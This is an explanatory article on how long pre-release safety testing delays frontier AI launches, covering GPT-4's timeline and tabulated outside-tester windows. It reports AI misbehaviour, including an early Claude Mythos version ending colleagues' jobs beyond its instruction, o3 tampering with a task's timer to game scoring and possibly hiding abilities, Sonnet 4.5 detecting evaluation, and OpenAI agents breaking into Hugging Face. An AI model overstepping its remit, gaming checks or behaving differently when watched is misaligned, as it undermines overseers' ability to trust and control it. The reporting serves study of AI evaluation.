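# How much pre-release safety testing delays frontier AI model launches

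## What happens between training and launch, and what counts as delay

Before an AI developer releases one of its strongest models, a so-called frontier model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour. Testers try to find out, for example, whether the model could help a beginner produce a biological weapon, or whether it can break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Most of the large developers have promised in writing to do this. METR (2025), in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compared the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies cover when or how often the company must run its tests, and eight name conditions under which it would stop a release. (METR is a non-profit that itself tests models before launch.)

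Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. It is hard to settle whether safety tests delay launches by months, by days or not at all, and much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things as delay.

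### The stages before a launch

Work on a model starts with pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from a very large body of data. Post-training follows: the developer turns the raw model into a usable product and, among other things, trains it to refuse harmful requests. After that the stages stop forming a neat queue. A good place to see this is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually on release day.)

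During post-training, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model and regularly ran automated behaviour tests. It also kept a version without any safeguards so that testers could measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The next step was internal use, in which Anthropic's staff work with the model, including in coding tools that act directly on company systems. Anthropic was worried enough about internal use to add a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before. During the review, only a small group could work with the first deployable version, while specialists ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel. They found no reason to stop, and staff got access on 24 February 2026.

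The worst behaviour appeared after the gate, in monitored everyday use. When a researcher asked one early version to end a single evaluation job, it ended every similar job that colleagues were running. Anthropic changed the training at several points to address such incidents. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. On 7 April Anthropic published the card and gave the model to a small set of partners for defensive security work, without a general release. The 42 days between the two dates included training, repairs, tests and daily use, so they can't all be counted as testing time.

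Developers also build safeguards around a model, such as filters that screen requests and monitors that can stop it mid-task. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Meanwhile, product teams prepare servers, prices, apps and documentation. Finally, managers review the findings and choose a general release, a restricted release or no release.

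How much of this can overlap depends on the test. Automated benchmarks take days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice at the large developers that belong to it. Closer examination of a model near a danger threshold, with manual tests and expert review, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the version to be tested. The slowest tests are trials in which novices attempt a simulated dangerous task with and without the model. These require so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every release. Developers can start some tests during training, and if early results look harmless, they can give a limited group of users access while the remaining tests continue.

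Early tests may reveal little because the model keeps changing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this also affects outside testers, since over a window of some weeks the version they are testing may come to differ too much from the one the company releases. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the finished model, but the launch may then have to wait for the results, so only this later testing can cause much delay.

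### A formula for the delay

Let S be the day on which the last safety work ends, and P the day on which everything else is ready. Then

testing delay = max(0, S − P)

In words: count the days by which safety work finished after everything else, and if it finished first, count zero.

Suppose a hypothetical model finishes pretraining on 1 February, and outside testers work on it from 12 May to 26 May. If the product is ready on 20 May, S − P is 6 days, and the company launches on 26 May, 6 days later than it could have. If the servers arrive late and the product isn't ready until 1 June, S − P is −6 days, so the formula gives a delay of zero and the company launches on 1 June. The testers do the same work in both cases, but it delays the launch only in the first.

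| | Product ready 20 May | Product ready 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 26 May | 1 June |
| Training-to-release gap | 114 days | 120 days |
| Testing window | 14 days | 14 days |
| Testing delay | 6 days | 0 days |

People often quote one of the lower three rows as if it were another. The training-to-release gap is the calendar time from the end of pretraining to release, so it includes post-training, product work, hesitation and holidays as well as any safety testing. In the table, the launch with the longer gap had no testing delay, so anyone who treats the gap as a measure of testing delay will rank the two launches in the wrong order. The best-known real gap is GPT-4's, at about seven months. According to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI also kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Neither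 figure alone shows how long the safety work lasted.

The testing window, meaning the period in which a given group of testers had the model before release, is a better guide because it sets an upper limit on the delay those tests could have caused. In the example, eliminating the testing time could have brought the launch forward to 12 May at the earliest, so the tests delayed it by between zero and 14 days.

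P is the weak point of the formula because safety work can delay P too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it hardened its infrastructure, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that pause made the finished model two weeks late, then P also moved by two weeks, and subtracting the two observed dates would miss the whole delay. P therefore has to be the day everything else would have been ready if safety work had taken no time, which can only be estimated.

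A company may also delay releasing a model that is tested and finished, perhaps to launch it at a conference or in a better week for news coverage. Those days come after both S and P and count toward neither.

### Testing, repair and waiting

"Safety work" includes activities that can delay a launch by very different amounts. Testing means looking for problems. Repair means fixing them, by retraining the model, adding filters or tightening security, and then checking that the fix holds. The developer may also wait for an outside body, such as a government agency that has asked for a fixed number of days before release.

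The invented model shows how much the split matters. The product date is still 1 June and the testers still finish on 26 May, but this time they report a serious weakness. Engineers need until 5 June to fix it, and an agency then takes until 12 June to respond. S is now 12 June and the delay is 11 days. Testing accounts for none of the delay, since it ended before the product was ready. Repair accounts for 4 days and waiting for the agency accounts for 7. A newspaper could still report that safety testing had delayed the launch by 11 days without being strictly wrong.

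OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra "to add safety testing", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it "strengthened and tested protections". Most of the work it describes is strengthening. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI did run more tests, but strengthening seems to have been the larger part of the delay, though OpenAI gave no breakdown in days.

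Repair is hard to separate from ordinary product work. A model that obeys every harmful request is both unsafe and a bad product, and the same round of post-training may fix both problems. Any count of repair days therefore depends on a judgement about which work the company would have done anyway.

A company can also impose a wait on itself. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This rule delays the company's internal research, but it delays the new model's launch only if the launch depends on that research.

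### The competing claims

On one view, caution delays launches by months and sometimes loses a company first place. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude "roughly six months" shortly before ChatGPT came out, and had arguably passed up the chance to have that moment for itself. In his November 2026 essay he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", a passage that Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* with some scepticism about how regularly the company does so. Others hold that testing now takes days and barely delays a launch. Buck thinks competition has pushed companies to release models "fairly quickly after they finish training and evaluations", and press reports in 2025 described testing periods cut to days. (Buck counts from the end of evaluations, so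 his remark is consistent with either short or long tests.) A middle position is that the tests are quick but fixing the problems they find can take much longer. The best recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI postponed in September 2026 because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The tests that exposed this flaw may have taken a week, but there is no fixed limit on how long the repair will take.

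### Which sources to trust on dates

System cards are the best source on past events because they are public and specific, so rivals, journalists and former staff can dispute them. They still contain mistakes. Anthropic corrected the Mythos card one day after publishing it, partly because a quotation attributed to Mythos had come from a different model. None of the corrections involved a date. A larger problem is that the developer chooses which dates to include.

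An external evaluator's report is at least as good a source for the testing window, since the evaluator knows which days its access began and ended. But the evaluator has no special knowledge of P. Charnock and colleagues complain that outside evaluators often receive little technical information of any kind, and developers have little reason to share their product schedules with them.

Executives' speeches and posts are much less reliable than that. Executives tend to give round numbers, often long after the event, and have an interest in how the delay sounds. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. But Anthropic's own staff first received an early version in February, and the company kept changing the training after that, so four months is better treated as an upper limit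 than as a measurement. A stock-market prospectus deserves more trust than a post, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Tech Trenches makes this point about Anthropic's filing of 26 October, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to the start of pretraining for its next model. The essay five weeks later put the delay at six weeks or more. The two statements are consistent, and the filing makes it more likely that the company did change its schedule.

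Leaks are the least reliable source for dates, though not for whether something happened. The Wall Street Journal reported the GPT-6.1 Astra story first, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. Such gossip tends to be right about the event but wrong about the week, and the people passing it on may not know why a date slipped.

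Leaks sometimes include a planned launch date, which most of the better sources lack and which is the closest an outsider can get to P. Companies seldom publish their plans. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for that pretraining run. The company is therefore the only source for both the plan and the delay, as it is for most launches. Outsiders can often date S to within a few days, but they usually have to guess P from what the company was still building at the time.

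## How GPT-4's seven months between training and release were spent

Developers rarely publish the date on which a model's training ended. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, which makes that launch a good one to try the formula on first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the month in which the model finished training. In the same month the company began to recruit outside experts to attack the model, and on 14 March 2023 it launched GPT-4. (The card also makes up the last sixty pages or so of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).)

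OpenAI does not give the exact day in August when GPT-4 finished training. The launch came 225 days after 1 August and 195 days after 31 August, so the gap between training and release was between 6.4 and 7.4 months. OpenAI also writes that it had been working on the model and its deployment plan "since early August", which suggests a figure near the top of that range.

### Six, seven or eight months

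Seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, but people also quote durations of six and eight months, both of which come from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, and it claimed on its product page to have spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned". In the version of the technical report released with the launch, it put the time spent on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" at eight months.

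The eight months of testing can't all have come after training, because at most 225 days passed between the end of training and the launch. Somebody may have counted each calendar month from August to March, which makes eight. Or OpenAI may have meant eight full months and included tests it ran during training, which was still under way on 14 July 2022, eight months before the launch.

In a newer edition of the card, OpenAI changed eight months to six and added a footnote explaining that some safety work had begun even earlier, "such as safety testing of earlier checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). The newer edition is easy to recognise because it mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI hadn't yet released in March 2023. A reference page titled *GPT 4* still gives the figure as eight months and lists August 2022 as the model's "initial availability date",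 although customers couldn't use it then.

Counted back literally from the launch, the six months began on 14 September 2022, between two and six weeks after training ended. OpenAI doesn't account for those weeks. They may have gone into a first round of post-training, or "six months" may be a round number. In the launch post, OpenAI dates its efforts to make GPT-4 safer "from the beginning of training", since it had already filtered the training data. The starting date of the safety work therefore depends on what one includes, but the formula uses only S, the end of safety work, and P, the day everything else would have been ready.

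### What "finished training" meant

The dispute over GPT-4 is mostly about P. Some people think the model was ready in August 2022 and that OpenAI held it back for more than half a year to test it. Others reply that "finished training" referred only to pretraining, and that OpenAI had no version it could release in 2022.

Much of what impressed people about GPT-4 in March 2023 was already there in August 2022. Its knowledge and reasoning came mostly from pretraining. When OpenAI gave the same multiple-choice exam questions to the model before and after post-training, the two versions did equally well on average.

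The raw model was not yet a usable product, though. According to OpenAI, it "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the questions". Because it merely continued text, users had to word their input carefully to get an answer at all. Even the experts OpenAI had recruited to attack the model found the raw version hard to work with, so the system card compares two later versions. OpenAI had tuned the first, GPT-4-early, to follow instructions, but with few safety measures. The second, GPT-4-launch, is the version it released.

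Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, also described the period as one of further training. He said in an interview that the company had spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*).

The best evidence, I think it is fair to say, is the use of data from ChatGPT.

 

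ChatGPT came out in late November 2022. OpenAI then collected answers that its users had flagged as false, had people compare them with alternatives, and used the results to train the models that score GPT-4's answers during post-training. This work can't have started before the end of November, which leaves at most 15 weeks until GPT-4's launch. The model released in March therefore can't have been finished in 2022.

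OpenAI may still have had a version it could have released earlier, since GPT-4-early followed instructions. Some observers guess that by the time ChatGPT came out, GPT-4's post-training was about as good as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's wasn't very good, and users could easily trick it into breaking its rules, but OpenAI released it anyway. The usual reply is that the same faults are worse in a stronger model, because a weak chatbot that turns hostile can't keep it up for long. That may well be true, but if hostile or harmful behaviour was the only thing wrong with the autumn version, the time OpenAI spent repairing it counts as part of the delay.

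### What OpenAI did between August and March

The expert red-teaming most clearly counts as safety work. More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law. The testing ran in rounds. OpenAI added safeguards, the experts attacked again, and OpenAI adjusted the model. Some attacks took preparation. One expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool for checking suppliers, then had it find purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. OpenAI doesn't say how long any expert had access to the model, though testers later remembered the time as generous compared with what they got for o3, a 2025 model.

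The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. But ARC never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and it couldn't train the model further for these tasks. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do this extra training before anyone could judge the launched model reliably. It launched GPT-4 in March without waiting for either, so it didn't require every known test to be complete before release.

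It is much harder to say how much of post-training was safety work. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write example answers and rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. For GPT-4, OpenAI added another score, from a copy of GPT-4 that used written rules to sort outputs into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a harmless answer. OpenAI rewarded the main model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

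GPT-4-early sometimes gave harmful help and sometimes refused innocent requests, and both faults needed correcting. Refusing innocent requests is plainly a product problem. Leaving out the extra score would have saved the time staff spent writing rules, collecting prompts and repeating rounds that had gone wrong, but not the whole training run, because the ordinary score was used in the same run. OpenAI gives no figure for that staff time.

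The work on false answers is also hard to classify, because OpenAI reports it as a safety measure but customers would want it too. OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a question, list any claims it had invented, rewrite the answer without them, and check again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the flawed and corrected answers as training data. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

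One of OpenAI's better-known figures is that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for forbidden content. This figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-4 itself improved between August and March.

| Work | Dates that OpenAI gives | What it served |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Recruitment from August 2022 | Safety |
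| ARC's tests | None | Safety |
| Tuning the model to follow instructions | None | Product |
| Training on refusals | None | Both |
| Reducing false answers | None, but partly after ChatGPT's launch | Both |
| Filters and monitoring for misuse | None | Safety |
| Internal attack on the launch version | 10 March 2023 | Safety |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | None | Mostly product |
| Prices, developer access, image input | Partly unfinished at launch | Product |

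OpenAI's descriptions of the six months differ in how much of the time they attribute to safety. According to the product page, OpenAI spent all of it making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". The launch post lists a broader set of results, including accuracy and how well users can steer the model's style. Lowe said the same months also made the model easier to use. His account is probably the most accurate, because he helped run the work and a company that wants to look careful has little reason to add ease of use to the list.

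OpenAI launched GPT-4 before it had enough servers or the full set of features ready. Developers had to join a waitlist, paying ChatGPT users had a message cap, and OpenAI warned that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Only one partner was working with image input. This makes it somewhat more likely that the launch date depended on the model itself, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI was waiting for a safer model or simply a better one.

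OpenAI's internal attack on the launch version took place on 10 March, four days before release. It seems to have been a last check, because OpenAI had tested several similar versions in the preceding weeks or months, and four days is very little time for another round of training. Safety work before the launch therefore ended between 10 and 14 March.

### Bing had GPT-4 five weeks earlier

The public could use GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it. Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, opened a preview of a new chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. On 14 March, Microsoft confirmed on its Bing blog that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4 that the company had adapted for search. If the preview counts as the release, the gap between training and release shrinks by 35 days, to between 160 and 190 days.

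The chatbot soon became notorious for argumentative replies and for accusations that users had mistreated it. One user posted an exchange on Reddit that included the chatbot's line "You have not been a good user." People who think GPT-4 wasn't ready in 2022 often cite this behaviour, arguing that a model that still behaved this way in February can hardly have been fit for release the previous autumn.

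This is decent evidence that post-training was difficult, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI's own version behaved. Microsoft had adapted the model, and outsiders don't know how old its copy was or how much the adaptation contributed to the hostility. OpenAI may have had a better-behaved version by then.

Bing also supports the opposite conclusion. By 7 February, Microsoft was willing to release a version of GPT-4 to the public despite its faults. If OpenAI could have offered a similar version in ChatGPT that day, and only safety work stopped it, then P was 7 February or earlier and the delay was at least 35 days. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Microsoft offered a preview that could draw on search results, while OpenAI was preparing a paid service for developers as well as a chatbot, and may have needed the five weeks for that.

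### The forecasters and a further six months

OpenAI also considered waiting longer. It worried that the launch would speed up a race between developers, lowering safety standards and bringing powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and cited it as one reason for the six months of work before launch. To study the risk, it recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing GPT-4's timing, publicity and sales method would affect it.

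The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch "by a further six months" would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI replied that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when a model has new abilities that anyone can use. It launched GPT-4 in March without saying why it had not waited longer. It may have thought that the first six months had already brought most of the benefit of waiting, or that the commercial cost of further delay was too high. OpenAI described its approach to such forecasts as "still experimental".

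The forecasters predicted how a further six-month delay would affect the AI race. They didn't judge whether GPT-4 needed more testing, and OpenAI doesn't report that they recommended a date. Describing their prediction as advice that OpenAI ignored, as people sometimes do, therefore goes a bit too far. Another six months would have moved the launch to September 2023 and made the gap between training and release longer than a year, but the extra time would have been a deliberate wait rather than testing.

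It is also unclear whether the concern about racing lengthened the actual wait. OpenAI names this concern as a motive but never says it delayed the launch of a ready model for this reason.

### Between zero days and about six months

The lower bound for the testing delay is zero. OpenAI may have needed until mid-March to make GPT-4 pleasant and accurate enough to sell, partly because it wanted to use what it had learned from ChatGPT. If red-teaming and the work on filters took place during that time, skipping them would not have moved the launch earlier than 14 March. OpenAI's documents don't rule this out.

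Safety work delayed GPT-4's launch by at most about six months. The delay was that long only if OpenAI would have been willing to sell something like GPT-4-early in mid-September 2022 and all the later work that held up the launch was safety work. Up to 225 days passed between the end of pretraining and the launch, but safety work could account for all of them only if OpenAI could have launched the raw model the day pretraining ended, and hardly anyone would have paid for that model.

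The delay is more likely to have been some weeks or a few months than zero or six months. A delay of zero would mean that no safety problem held up the rest of the project in seven months. Yet Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the model's better safety results and the new monitoring had "made us feel that it is appropriate to proceed", which sounds like a condition the company had to meet first. A delay of six months would mean that OpenAI gained almost nothing commercially from half a year of post-training, which Lowe's account contradicts.

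To narrow the range, we would need to know when OpenAI first had a version that was good enough to sell, safety aside. The closest match in the system card is GPT-4-early, which OpenAI describes at length but doesn't date. If that version was good enough to sell and existed by September, the upper bound stands. If OpenAI had nothing that good until mid-January, the delay was at most about two months.

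## How many days outside testers had

OpenAI did not publish how long outside testers had with GPT-4. For about a dozen later models, the developer or the tester has published how long testing lasted or when it started and ended, and these periods range from three working days to about three weeks. These tests therefore can't have delayed a launch by months, and in several cases they can't have delayed it by much more than a week.

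### The published windows

The dates are scattered across system cards and testers' reports, some well over a hundred pages long. The web page *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects many of these dates. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research for the page. Its author then spot-checked and corrected the result, and asks readers to check the original sources.

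That is good advice, since the page credits a sentence by Charnock and colleagues to "Stein et al." The dates seem more reliable than the bibliography. The figure for GPT-4.5 matches the one in that model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), and the figures for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 match those in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards for those models. The rows below sourced only to the compilation still need the same check.

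METR did most of the dated tests. The others come from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and from SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology and biosecurity.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Published window | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 | Compilation |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | Compilation |
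| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 | Compilation |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10 to 15 | OpenAI; compilation |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | About 15 | Compilation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September, less than a week | At most 5 | Anthropic; Charnock and colleagues |
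| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 | Compilation |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | Compilation |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Compilation |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Compilation |

Testers and developers count days differently, which matters when the windows are this short. UK AISI had Opus 4.5 for 8 days, starting on a Thursday and including a weekend, and Opus 4.6 for 3 working days. Its time therefore fell by half, from six working days to three, although comparing 8 with 3 suggests a drop of more than 60%. The compilation also counts METR's time with o1-preview as 6 days, by subtracting the first date from the last (9 − 3), and SecureBio's time with GPT-5.5 as 8 days, by including both the first day and the last. The two windows differ by only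 one day if both are counted the same way.

The two figures for o3 may not conflict either. OpenAI writes that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR writes of "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so the figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 working days with the models, and its three weeks probably include something else, such as writing up the results.

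Outside testers usually work on a model at the same time, so adding their testing periods together would overstate the delay. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's counterpart, had a week with Opus 4.6. If UK AISI's three days fell within that week, the two bodies could have delayed the launch by a week at most.

### What fits into a week

An outside tester that gets a model seven days before launch has less than seven days to test it, because it also has to connect its own tools to the model, read the results, and write a summary in time for the system card. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday with UK AISI's findings already in the card. METR got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but describes the evaluation as three weeks of work.

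Usage limits also reduce how much testing outside testers can do in the time they have. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said they often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, with other testers. For example, a tester who needs 60,000 answers from a connection that allows 1,000 an hour would need two and a half days working alone. If four testers with the same needs shared the cap equally, each would need ten days.

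A tester also can't do much in a week unless the tests already exist, and good tests are getting expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The table doesn't include the work of building tests because it happens before the testing period starts.

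METR had a week to test GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI's card, METR ran "quick experiments" on an earlier checkpoint, using software it had tuned for a different model, o1. OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal results. METR's scores fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, as OpenAI's own had, which made both sets of results more believable. A week was therefore enough to check OpenAI's results, but hardly enough to look for dangers that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

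METR had twice as long to test o3 and found more. The model cheated in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one programming task, making a piece of code run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by altering the timer. METR couldn't rule out that o3 was also hiding some of its abilities. It saw no sign of this in what the model wrote, but the signs might not be visible there. More days alone wouldn't have solved that problem, since OpenAI's summary suggests that testers would probably need to examine the model's internal reasoning.

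The right length for a testing window also depends on how large a step forward the model is. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it scored below models already on sale in most tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable", the threshold at which its policy requires a comprehensive assessment. A week of testing is less alarming for models like these than for a large step forward, but the company that wants to launch the model is also the one judging the size of the step.

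The table leaves out the developers' own tests. OpenAI ran automated tests of GPT-4.5 for dangerous abilities throughout training and did a final round on the version it launched. Anthropic tested many versions of Sonnet 4.5 in the same way. Internal testing may therefore last months even when outside testers get only a week, and mostly take place before the model is ready to launch anyway.

### The Financial Times story of April 2025

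The best-known claim about testing time comes from Cristina Criddle's April 2025 Financial Times story, which *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reprints at length. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Criddle that it had become less thorough, with too little time and money for finding and reducing risks. OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" to test its newest models, down from several months. Her sources blamed competition from Meta, Google, xAI and others.

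In the story's main example, OpenAI wanted to release o3 as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week for their checks. One tester called this "reckless" because the tests had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The sources also complained about what OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had promised to build customised versions of its models, trained further on specialised material such as virology, to see what a determined attacker could do with them. This takes expert help, special data sets, engineers and computing power. According to the story, OpenAI had done it only in a limited way and with an older, weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety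 report for o3-mini mentions such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't keeping the promise. A former member of the technical staff objected to testing checkpoints and then releasing a different version.

OpenAI replied that its tests took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automation. It said that there was no agreed approach to customised versions, that its own methods were the best it could do, and that it described them openly in its reports. It called the checkpoints "basically identical" to the released models. It also said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

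So OpenAI didn't dispute that testing had become shorter. The disagreement is about whether it had become worse.

GPT-4.5, released six weeks before the story, shows what OpenAI may have meant by efficiency. OpenAI reused attacks that people had developed against its recent models, o3-mini and deep research, because these were still hard for a new model to resist. It did not have experts attack the model afresh, as it had with GPT-4. Running stored attacks can be much quicker than organising a new campaign, but they probe for the faults of the older models, and a new model may have different ones.

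Not every tester had "just days" with o3. METR had 15 days or three weeks, at least twice as long as the testers in the story. The two accounts can both still be right. OpenAI's card for o3 lists four other outside organisations that tested the model before release: UK AISI, its American counterpart, Apollo Research (a non-profit that tests models for deception) and the security company Pattern Labs. OpenAI gives no dates for any of them. It also writes that outside testers received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A group could easily have had an early version for two weeks and the final one for three days, and its complaint could have been about the final one.

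Shorter retellings left out this distinction. The original story said that "some testers" of o3 had "less than a week". The Decoder wrote that testers in general had "just days", and Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that the company used to allow months and "now gives just days".

The comparison with GPT-4 has a similar problem. The six-month figure is fairly reliable, because the Financial Times (2023) reported in April 2023, long before the argument over o3, that the red team worked over that period. But it covers the whole programme, with all its rounds of attacks and fixes, while the "days" are the time one group had with one model. Nobody has published the length of the whole programme for o3, so it is impossible to say how much of the apparent drop comes from this difference in what was measured.

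The best argument for long windows is that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, longer than any window in the table. But later testers may not need as long, because they can start with methods that GPT-4's testers had to work out as they went along. OpenAI was also changing the model at the time, so a capability found in the second month might not have existed in the first. The tester didn't tell the newspaper which capabilities they were, so the argument remains unsettled.

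### When the time ran out

The record for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that outside tests aren't a condition for launch. If they were, an unfinished test should have postponed it. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. There were eight working days from the second checkpoint through the day before launch, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in the compilation, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

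Anthropic launched without an assessment from Apollo. It had other tests to rely on, including its own and those of the two government bodies, and it printed Apollo's explanation in the card. The missing assessment did not delay the launch, which waited at most for the few days of testing Apollo did.

Sonnet 4.5 was a milder case. Apollo and UK AISI both produced findings in less than a week, which they called preliminary or early. Apollo saw less deception than in the models it used for comparison. But Sonnet 4.5 also recognized unusually often that it was being tested, and its output stated this unambiguously in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this recognition was part of the reason for the good behavior. Anthropic published this doubt at launch without resolving it. It expected the findings to hold for the released model because its own tests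 had shown no significant differences between that model and the version the testers had.

METR's work on o1-preview and o1-mini ended the same way. METR found that neither model did better than the best public model it had already tested, but wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", so the models might have been able to do more than its tests showed. METR stopped on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released the models on 12 September. More time might have helped, though it is difficult to prove that a model can't do something, however long the testing lasts.

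In all three cases the developer decided when testing ended, and testers submitted whatever findings they had by then. This makes S, the end of safety work in the formula, partly the developer's choice. If a company fixes its launch date first and then gives testers whatever days remain, outside testing causes no delay however long it lasts. The windows of five or six working days for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 seem to fit that pattern, but they would also fit a company postponing a finished product by a week to let the testers in, and outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing P.

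Some testers want to avoid the problem by starting earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued on X in July 2026 that the release is no longer the important moment, since a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face during a test, which gave his argument some force. Testing during training would also put less pressure on the launch date, because the product isn't ready by then. But the model may still change after an early test.

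### A trend, or patchy disclosure

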